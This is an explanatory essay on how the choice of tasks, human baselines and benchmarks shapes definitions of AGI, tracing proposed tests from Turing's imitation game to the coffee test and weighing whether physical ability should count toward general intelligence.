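# How the choice of tasks and benchmarks defines AGI, and what changes when physical tasks count

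## Why does defining AGI come down to choosing tasks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with abilities as broad as a human being's. Unlike a program that can only play chess, an AGI would be able to handle whatever a person can, including problems its builders never anticipated. Several leading AI companies say they are racing to build one, yet Fortune (2026) found the term "stubbornly amorphous", and some computer scientists avoid it because they think nobody can define or measure it. This vagueness matters in practice because some official strategies and policies already refer to AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang argues, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that no regulation could fit all of its definitions.

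### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about weapons that warned new technologies could set off an arms race. The paper describes AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data, or planning a battle. The earliest known definition therefore included a short list of tasks, which leaned towards war and heavy industry because those were Gubrud's subject.

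The phrase reached AI researchers separately, through a book about ambitious AI projects that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ). Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". None of them knew of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the name but found the alternatives worse. He later helped organise a workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008, and told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he wanted these meetings to stay neutral about how to build such a system.

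Under the book's own definition, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems unknown when it was created. This definition names no jobs. It is closer than Gubrud's list to what most people mean by "general", but much harder to check. An examiner can watch a system run a factory, but has to decide which problems count as "a variety" before watching a system solve them. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system is better at some problems than at others. Anyone who calls a system "general" therefore has to specify the range of problems they mean.

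### Why a human comparison needs a list

Defining AGI by comparison with people still requires choosing tasks. Humans are general, so a machine that matches them is general too, but no one could test everything a human can do, so every test covers only a sample.

People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a common "g factor", while others attribute it to schooling and culture. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also follow a recipe and find the courthouse, though the exam covers neither. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American that the same inference does not hold for machines. A machine may match a person's exam score and still be unable to do things that the person can do. Its score therefore doesn't establish whether it can do tasks that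 the exam leaves out.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that learning one task can give a system general ability. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, learn by predicting the next word of a text. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he says that predicting words well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task can attempt an open-ended set of others. On that view, AGI arrived with the early language models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, doesn't call such systems general, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the entire internet first. The two may agree about what the models can do but judge generality differently, Agüera y Arcas by the range of tasks a model can attempt and Bach by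 how much it must read to learn. Whether a model counts as AGI therefore still depends on the choice of what to measure, even if the model learned from a single task.

### Three choices inside every criterion

Once a definition of AGI specifies a list of tasks, a human baseline and a rule for combining the results, it becomes a criterion that a system can pass or fail.

The task list is the set of tasks or abilities that count toward AGI. If one list includes only office work and another adds cooking and plumbing, the same system can qualify as AGI under the first list but not the second.

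A human baseline specifies which people an AI is compared with and what level of performance among them it must reach. A chess program that beats most adults can still fall short if the baseline is grandmasters. Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses expert performance as the baseline.

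A definition of AGI also needs an aggregation rule to combine the separate scores into one verdict. Suppose a system outscores 99% of people on nine abilities and only 10% of people on the tenth. Its average is about 90, its minimum is 10, and a count of abilities above the human median gives nine out of ten. Someone using the average would judge the system close to AGI, while someone using the minimum would judge it far away.

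Many well-known definitions leave these details unspecified. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". It doesn't specify what share of the work counts as "most", which humans are the baseline, or which tasks the work includes. DeepMind's 2023 proposal for levels of AGI, as Scientific American points out, did not specify the tasks, how many of them a system must perform to be general, or how to establish the human comparison.

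Breadth and level of performance are also easy to confuse. Musser's article contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. The task list determines how broad a system's abilities must be, and the baseline determines how well it must perform, so two people can agree on one and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

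### What a test score measures

In practice the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

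A task has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability such as reasoning, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, so researchers look for indirect signs. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should broadly agree with one another and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. Bean and colleagues give an exam that forbids calculators as an example of poor validity. It uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

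A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, read and coded by 29 experts, found that 47.8% of the articles that defined what they were measuring relied on a contested definition. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4% of the articles compared models with a human baseline, and a test without human scores cannot by itself support a claim that a system has reached human level. The sample stops in 2024, and newer benchmarks may do better.

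Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which the top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found it in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score and the fifth-best with the statistical noise in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

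Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, which the formula computes from the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best system scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The standard error is about 7.5 points, R is about 0.27, and S is 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues label very high. If the fifth system scored 75% instead, S would drop to about 0.03. Because the index measures how closely scores bunch together, five systems all scoring about 30% would also get a high value, a case Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Saturation also does not mean human level, since systems can bunch below the human score, or pass it and remain easy to tell apart.

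A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act during a test. The harness controls what the model sees, when it retries and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. Burnell and colleagues still favour testing the whole system, but admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator.

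The effect is not always so large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three newer models in three harnesses each and found that accuracy hardly changed for two of the models, while the third lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness. Across 642 tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model explained 2.7%, and the harness explained 0.3%. The model's share was likely to be small because only three models were compared, but the result is still a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of the model alone.

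Performance also varies widely across whole fields of ability. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. This is why the aggregation rule matters so much. If a system's abilities were even, its average and minimum scores would be nearly the same, and there would be no need to argue about which to use.

### One adult or all of humanity

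Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that writers often confuse two meanings of "as general as a human". One is the ability of an average educated adult to plan, move about, use their hands, think abstractly and understand what they see. The other is what humanity as a whole can do, with members who can specialise in medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess.

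A criterion that asks one system to match the best human at everything sets a standard no human has ever met, since no surgeon is also a leading mathematician, a master plumber and a chess champion. A criterion based on one educated adult is far lower and leaves out most of the expert work that makes AGI economically interesting. An educated adult who cannot perform surgery today might be able to after a decade of training, so the verdict also depends on whether the examiner tests what a system can do now or what it can learn to do.

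Goldfeder and colleagues would drop both readings. They argue that people are good at what they evolved to do, and call themselves general because they cannot see which abilities they lack. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replies that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three. This dispute matters less for testing, because a criterion can use humans as a yardstick without assuming that they are general in an absolute sense, as long as it specifies which humans.

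### Desk tasks, simulated bodies and real ones

The most disputed boundary in the task list is between tasks a person can do at a computer and tasks that require a body. Gubrud's example of piloting an airplane includes both. Planning the route and fuel is a desk task, which a person could do entirely through a computer. A flight simulator adds a simulated body. The system must read instruments and move controls from moment to moment, but the weather is programmed, a crash does no damage, and the system can try the same landing ten thousand times. Landing a real aircraft in a crosswind is a physical task, which requires sensing and moving things in the real world, where sensors can misread and a bad attempt may destroy the aircraft. Success in the simulator is some evidence that the system could land a real aircraft, but only a real flight can show how much of the skill carries over.

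Remote control makes it a little harder to separate physical tasks from non-physical ones. A drone pilot in a control room does the whole job through a screen, but the task is still physical because the result depends on a machine moving through real air.

An embodiment requirement is a rule that a system must perform physical tasks, through a robot or some other body, to count as AGI. METR's definition has no such rule. It covers the vast majority of non-physical work and treats general-purpose robots as a possible later result of AGI. Definitions often exclude physical tasks with a single adjective. Hassabis, for example, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and Goldfeder and colleagues remark that "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. But Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their catalogue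 of cognitive abilities, alongside control of a computer.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026) and gave no test for it.

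## Which tests of AGI have been proposed, and when did physical tasks drop out?

Brockman gave no test, but researchers had been proposing them since before the term AGI existed. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared GPT-6 Astra with many of these proposals in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The best-known proposals differ on whether a machine needs a body. Some tests originally required physical work, but later writers left out that requirement when they summarised them.

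### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

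Turing deliberately left the body out of his imitation game, and thought it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, and although they may boast about their strength, the interrogator cannot make them prove it. Turing didn't think a body was necessary for learning either. He suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and educating it, and accepted that it might have no legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication, although Keller learned her first words through touch.

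The game tests how well a machine imitates a person, which is not quite the same as how much it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly, so failure would not show that it couldn't think. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges.

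Turing also set no pass mark beyond the comparison with the man. The 30% threshold that people often attach to the test comes from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges that it was human, which matched the forecast but did not meet the game's own standard. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed and whether passing would show intelligence.

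Conducting the test by typing may not remove the body from it as completely as Turing hoped. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that only something that has a human body and has lived a human life could pass a rigorous version of the typed test. If so, the test is too hard to be useful. The paper compares it to testing people's strength with a 25-tonne rock, which nobody can lift.

### The Total Turing Test

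In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) added physical tasks to Turing's test. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything real people can do, among real objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from human behaviour. The robot doesn't have to look human, because Harnad agreed with Turing that appearance is a poor reason to deny that something has a mind. But he objected that people do much more than exchange messages, since they also recognise, handle and describe the things around them.

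Harnad wanted the test to cover the whole range of human abilities because he thought many wrong theories of the mind could explain chess alone or conversation alone, just as many wrong laws of motion could fit a few objects. He also doubted that a machine could talk sensibly about objects indefinitely without having encountered any, so he suspected that it would need robotic abilities to pass even Turing's typed test, although the interrogator would never test them directly. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found Harnad's reasons for adding robotic abilities to the test unconvincing.

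Harnad was asking how to tell whether something has a mind, so he did not need a practical exam. As a criterion for AGI, his test is very demanding but incomplete, because it specifies neither a human baseline nor a list of tasks.

### The employment test

*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reported complaints that Turing's test was too focused on language and had no grounding in the physical world. In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing it with an employment test, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson did not say who would judge this, so presumably whoever pays for the work decides what is acceptable.

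He illustrated the test with 22 job titles, a list that Nilsson also used in his lecture slides. Eight are plainly manual, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer. About eight, such as programmer, paralegal and proofreader, are mostly desk work. The other six, such as security guard and receptionist, are harder to classify. If every title counts equally, a system confined to a computer could score from 8/22 (36%) to 14/22 (64%), depending on how many of those six it could do.

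Whether that is enough depends on how many of the jobs a system must be able to do. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and replied that humans do all of them. But elsewhere in the article he wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Under this looser rule, a system with no body might pass, since a score of 64% is a majority, though 36% is not.

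By July 2022, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* had reduced the employment test to performing one economically important job at least as well as humans do. This is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", but the test no longer required a range of jobs or any physical work, so a system that could only proofread might pass.

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak usually gets credit for the coffee test, but he began by predicting, in a 2007 interview, that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee" (quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). He thought a person needed 10 or 20 years of life to learn everything the task involves, including how to find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. According to an undated Assembly Magazine report, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could make coffee in his own home.

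J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology researcher, turned the remark into a test at a workshop in Tennessee in October 2009. He set out the rules in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A robot starts at the door of a typical house whose occupant has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Hall guessed that a 10-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

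Although making coffee is a single task, Hall argued that the only economical way to pass the test was to build a robot that could learn coffee-making and similar chores. He admitted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but said they would find it much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. Charcoal Design had already answered Wozniak with nearly the opposite argument, that programmers can write instructions for any task they fully understand, as they did for chess, without giving the machine a human's ability to learn. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of generality only while specialised solutions remain expensive.

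### The robot student test

A machine passes Ben Goertzel's robot student test if it enrols at a university, passes the same classes as human students, and earns a degree. In his survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Goertzel cites a robot graduating from elementary school or university as one fairly straightforward test of human-level AGI, but he considers partial progress much harder to measure.

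The physical demands of Goertzel's robot student test depend on the degree, since a chemistry student has to handle glassware while a philosophy student could do most of the work by typing. In 2022, Wikipedia's short description of the test mentioned a robot only in its name. By May 2024, Wikipedia had added that language models could pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. However, exams are only part of what the robot would have to do. A list of tests in Virtual Humans' *Artificial General Intelligence* separates an online student test, for a machine that takes an internet course, from a robot student test, for one that enrols like anyone else. The same list loosens the coffee test by allowing the house to be virtual.

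### A roadmap with one compulsory robot

Hall and Goertzel were among the twelve researchers who developed the workshop's ideas into a roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They adopted Nilsson's goal and described the coffee test as a special case of it. They promised seven scenarios but gave only six their own headings.

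Of the proposed scenarios, only the coffee test strictly requires a robot. In the video-game scenario, a system learns to play a wide range of games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. The preschool scenario places a robot or a virtual agent among blocks, balls and people, and gives it tasks like those psychologists use with young children. Two other scenarios involve no body. In one, a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and in the other, it turns a story into a film sequence or describes a film in words. The school scenario places an avatar on a big screen in a real high-school classroom, where hidden staff may do its speech recognition if necessary.

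Adams and colleagues allowed researchers to "finesse" vision and fine-motor control in some scenarios by using an approximate substitute or even a human stand-in. They wanted groups with different approaches to make progress in parallel while the underlying technology improved. Their list of 14 broad areas of human competence did include actuation, which covers physical skills, tool use and navigation. But they also suggested that a system that did well on 90% of the areas, in several scenarios, would be "almost there". A system that failed only actuation would have 13 of the 14, or 93%, so it could still meet that threshold.

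| Test | Task | Body needed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (1950) | Pass as human in typed conversation | No | An interrogator |
| Total Turing Test (1991) | Do everything people can do, indistinguishably from them | Yes, a robot | People who observe it |
| Employment test (2005) | Do the jobs people do for pay | Yes, for many jobs | None named |
| Coffee test (2009) | Make and serve coffee in an unfamiliar home | Yes, a robot | None named; the coffee must suit the householder |
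| Robot student test | Take university classes and earn a degree | Yes in name; in practice it depends on the course | The university |
| Video games (2012) | Learn many unfamiliar games | No, only a game controller | Game scores and learning time |
| Preschool (2012) | Show the cognitive behaviour of a young child | Robot or virtual body | Child-psychology tasks |
| Reading (2012) | Complete the grade-school reading curriculum | No | School reading assessments |
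| Story or scene (2012) | Turn stories into scenes, and scenes into words | No | Standard tests, with children for comparison |
| School (2012) | Learn in a real high-school class | Virtual body | Academic results, student surveys and psychological measures |

### Moravec's paradox and the move to the desk

The robot tests in this table include some tasks that children do without much thought. Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, is that such tasks tend to be hard for machines, while arithmetic and other work that people find difficult is often easy for them. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people barely notice using them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and takes conscious effort, so people overestimate how difficult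 it is. Programmers can't write exact rules for adjusting the grip on a slipping mug, as they can for addition, because no one can say exactly how they do it.

Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. In her account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

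Some later definitions of AGI explicitly exclude the physical work that earlier proposals included. Gubrud's 1997 definition included work in mines and factories, and Nilsson's 2005 job list included roofing and dishwashing. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates systems on "nonphysical tasks", and METR's 2025 definition covers only non-physical work. The employment test changed in a similar way when it was shortened.

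However, a body was never a universal requirement. Turing excluded it in 1950. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, written for the book that gave AGI its name, defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", and Wang and Goertzel, in *What Is the Matter Here?*, described it as a general-purpose capability. Neither definition mentions a body. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the concept of AGI was inspired by the g factor, an idea from mental testing. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* records that, in the year of the coffee test, a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference used four milestones, none of them specifically physical: passing a Turing test, third-grade ability, Nobel-level science and superhuman ability.

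A definition that doesn't mention a body can still cover physical tasks. "The ability to learn anything" would include learning to cook, and OpenAI's "economically valuable work" could include plumbing. The documented change is therefore narrower than Mitchell's summary suggests, because only some prominent definitions now exclude physical tasks that earlier ones included or left open. Other writers still include such tasks. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) argues that a Turing test for AGI would also require practical skills such as navigating natural environments and repairing things, and in 2026 Burnell and colleagues still counted controlling a robot as a cognitive ability.

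Mitchell's explanation for the change is an interpretation. Adams and colleagues come closest to confirming it, because they let researchers work around weak vision and motor control until the technology improved. But they did this to help research progress, and they kept a robot in the final roadmap. The success of language models may have mattered as much as the failures of robots. By 2023, the systems people most wanted to classify worked mainly through text, so anyone writing a definition had a practical reason to choose tasks those systems could attempt.

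## Does general intelligence require physical ability?

Some definitions of AGI may leave out physical tasks for convenience, but that doesn't settle whether they should. People who argue for an embodiment requirement usually rely on one of three claims, and they often shift from one to another. The developmental claim is that a mind can become generally intelligent only by growing up in a body. The diagnostic claim is that physical tasks reveal strengths and weaknesses that no desk task would. The definitional claim is that "general" includes physical work, so a system that can't do physical work isn't general.

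None of these claims implies the others. For example, the developmental claim could be true alone. Suppose engineers find that only systems trained in robots learn to reason well. They could then copy the trained system onto a server with no robot attached, and written tests might measure its abilities perfectly. An examiner whose definition of AGI covers only cognitive work would call it AGI.

Now suppose that a system trained only on text passes every desk test but fails at running a kitchen, because it can't pick out the few details that matter among hundreds. The diagnostic claim is then true, since the kitchen test revealed a general weakness that the desk tests didn't. The developmental claim may still be false, because more text might fix the weakness, and the examiner's definition may not count cooking.

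The definitional claim can also hold without the others. Even if a system could learn all about plumbing from text, and desk tests could predict exactly how well it would fix a pipe, a definition that includes plumbing would still require the system to be able to fix the pipe.

### Does a mind need a body to develop?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known engineering version of the developmental claim. Most AI programs of the time had a central reasoner that worked on symbols such as "box" and "banana", and their designers assumed that a vision system would supply the symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that the right description depends on the task. A program needs to know where the boxes are to reach some bananas, but it needs different information to decide whether the bananas are rotten. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds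 that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He argued that such a system has little use for an internal model because "the world is its own best model".

Brooks built robots on this principle. The lowest layer of his robot Allen treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle. A second layer set a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered the robot toward distant places while the lower layers kept it from hitting anything.

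Like Moravec, he also argued from evolution's timeline. By his dates, the first vertebrates appeared 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he concluded that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can cope with a changing world. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the great breakthrough and AI researchers could start with them, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

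That comparison involved the mobile robots of the 1980s, and Brooks's approach had its own weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations its designers fully considered beforehand. The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because engineers may be able to develop abilities in a different order from natural selection.

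Language models suggest that general intelligence does not require physical ability. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems are already generally intelligent. They sort the evidence into tiers, and the expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they think the leading models have reached the expert tier, which the models did without moving through physical space.

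A defender of the developmental claim can reply that the models got their grounding indirectly, from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim, because it doesn't require the machine itself to have a body.

Other versions of the claim start from biology. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews neuroscience on how the body contributes to advanced cognition, including language, and concludes that AGI will need a physical body. This evidence is about how people develop, so applying it to machines takes a further argument. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Bing W. Brunton is more cautious. She observes that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent are humans and animals, which have bodies, so developing embodied systems "may be a necessary path". But humans and animals are also made of living cells,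 and few people would make that a requirement. Chen and colleagues try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans have only because of how they evolved.

Brunton also argues more specifically that a body does part of the brain's work. The mechanics of a limb can greatly simplify the job of controlling it, and constant feedback corrects errors. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* gives Tetris as an example of people using action to think. Experienced players rotate a falling piece on the screen to see how it would fit, rather than only imagining it, and they solve the problem faster that way. But Tetris is a desk task. The players need a world that responds to what they do, and software with a screen and a keyboard has one. A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy site Daily Nous' post about the *Nature* article, similarly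 thought that what matters is feedback from an environment.

Evidence from people with sensory impairments doesn't settle the question. Philosophy Now's *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* reports that Agüera y Arcas pointed to deaf-blind children as a sign that language might be enough. But these children can still touch things and move, as could Helen Keller, whom Turing used as an example. Their cases show that a mind can develop without sight or hearing, but leave open whether it can develop without a body.

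Even if general intelligence can develop only in a body, that gives examiners no reason to add a physical test, because any system that passed a sufficiently good non-physical test would have had a body. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues accept that a body may be necessary to acquire the knowledge some cognitive tasks need, and might therefore be critical to some paths to AGI. They still define AGI by what a system can do, rather than by how it came to do it.

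### What physical tasks can expose

In 2022, Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. To pass, an artificial animal has to behave indistinguishably from a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The tests would start with worms and flies and go on to fish, rodents and primates. Following Moravec, they thought that most of the work of building general AI lay in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

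The test was meant to expose a lack of flexibility. A self-driving car might treat an empty plastic bag blowing across the road as something to avoid no matter what, because its software lacks information about what a bag is or how little harm one can do. A written exam could miss this weakness if the software had been trained to produce the right sentences about plastic bags.

The embodied Turing test would be an odd criterion for AGI, though. A perfect artificial beaver would be a major achievement in physical control, but it couldn't read. Zador and colleagues proposed the test as a roadmap for research. They expected the step from animals to humans to be small, but that is only a forecast.

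Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, apply the diagnostic claim to AGI. Their best argument is that a written question leaves out most of the situation. Their example is the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer may depend on whose banana it is, whether the person has an allergy, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Someone writing a test question about this has to choose which of these facts to mention, and that choice does part of the system's work. In a real kitchen, the system has to find the relevant facts itself and act in real time, in conditions that never repeat exactly.

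Tan and Jaiswal then argue by elimination. Neither superhuman chess nor high scores on a wide range of exams persuaded people that AGI had arrived. They expect that written tests of common sense would persuade some people, but not enough. They conclude that most discerning AI researchers will not be fully convinced until a system has successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled surroundings for an extended period.

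Tan and Jaiswal's case for a robot test is partly a prediction about what will persuade experts, and at least some experts, including Chen and colleagues, have since been persuaded without a robot. Their process of elimination also doesn't rule out every other test. Running a small company from a laptop for a year would be just as unscripted and unrepeatable as working in a kitchen, and nobody would have picked out the relevant facts in advance. A long, open-ended desk task could therefore provide much of what they want from a robot test, but it can't test physical contact with objects, including grip, balance and corrections within a fraction of a second.

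Better evidence for the diagnostic claim would come from comparing systems that score equally on desk tasks but differently on physical ones. If the systems with higher physical scores also handled other kinds of unfamiliar problems better, the physical tasks would be measuring something general that the desk tasks missed. If those systems were better only at physical tasks, the case for counting such tasks would have to rest on the definitional claim.

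### Why two frameworks leave physical ability out

Whether "general" includes physical work is a choice that no experiment can settle. The essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* acknowledges that the answer depends on the definition, then adopts one under which AGI must be at least as good as a human in every respect. Since some useful work is physical, the conclusion that AGI requires embodiment follows almost immediately.

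Morris and colleagues suggest in *Levels of AGI* that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. They note that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call this exclusion "unexplained" and find it puzzling, because physical tasks look no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. In their view, ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement that also affects which systems people build. "Unexplained" is a little harsh, since *Levels of AGI* does give reasons, but they are weak. What most definitions do is a matter of custom, and a lag in robotics is a reason to expect systems to fail a physical test, not a reason to drop it. *Levels of AGI* also recognises that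 physical ability adds generality, but its scale of generality covers only non-physical tasks, so a system that learned to cook and lay bricks would stay at the same level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes motor skills and touch on a clearer principle. Its test is meant to measure the mind itself and not its "actuators or sensors", the parts that move a body and take in information. A poor gripper shouldn't count against the software that controls it, just as a weak arm doesn't make a person less intelligent.

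The principle is sound, but the framework applies it inconsistently. It excludes touch because touch depends on sensors, yet two of its ten abilities are based on sight and hearing. It also excludes motor skills but measures reaction time and how quickly and accurately a system can move a pointer, such as a virtual mouse. Tan and Jaiswal had already argued that if navigation and motor control are "just robotics", one could strip away vision and language in the same way, until AGI meant only abstract learning, planning and reasoning. They add that older AI research tried to study these abstractions separately and oversimplified the problem. Even planning a route requires knowing how much headroom the planner's body needs and how much weight the floor will bear.

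Some researchers have supported both kinds of test. Yoshua Bengio co-authored both the embodied Turing test paper and *A Definition of AGI*. Gary Marcus, another co-author of that definition, had earlier proposed five tests of AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Yann LeCun also co-authored the embodied Turing test paper, although Tan and Jaiswal find little or no mention in his work on world models that human-level AI needs a body. These positions are compatible because a researcher can think that physical tasks are a good goal, or a revealing test, without making them part of the definition of AGI.

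### The paralysed person

The most familiar objection to an embodiment requirement is that a paralysed person is still generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues use the example of Stephen Hawking, who continued his work in physics when he could barely move and spoke through a synthesiser. According to Daily Nous, they also give two imaginary examples, an alien that communicates only by radio and a brain in a vat.

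Hawking's case refutes the rule that anything intelligent must be able to move when tested. It is weaker evidence against the claim that minds need bodies to develop, because Hawking grew up with a working body and fell ill as an adult. The brain in a vat doesn't help against that claim, since anyone who accepts it will doubt that a brain could grow up in a vat and become intelligent.

Despite this objection, physical tests may still be informative about machines. People could judge what Hawking understood without watching him make coffee, because they knew how human abilities tend to go together and that a disease of the nerves that control the muscles had stopped him from moving. He could have told someone else how to make the coffee. As Mitchell warned, a machine's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at others, so an examiner who has never seen a system handle objects doesn't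 know whether it could do so if it had arms.

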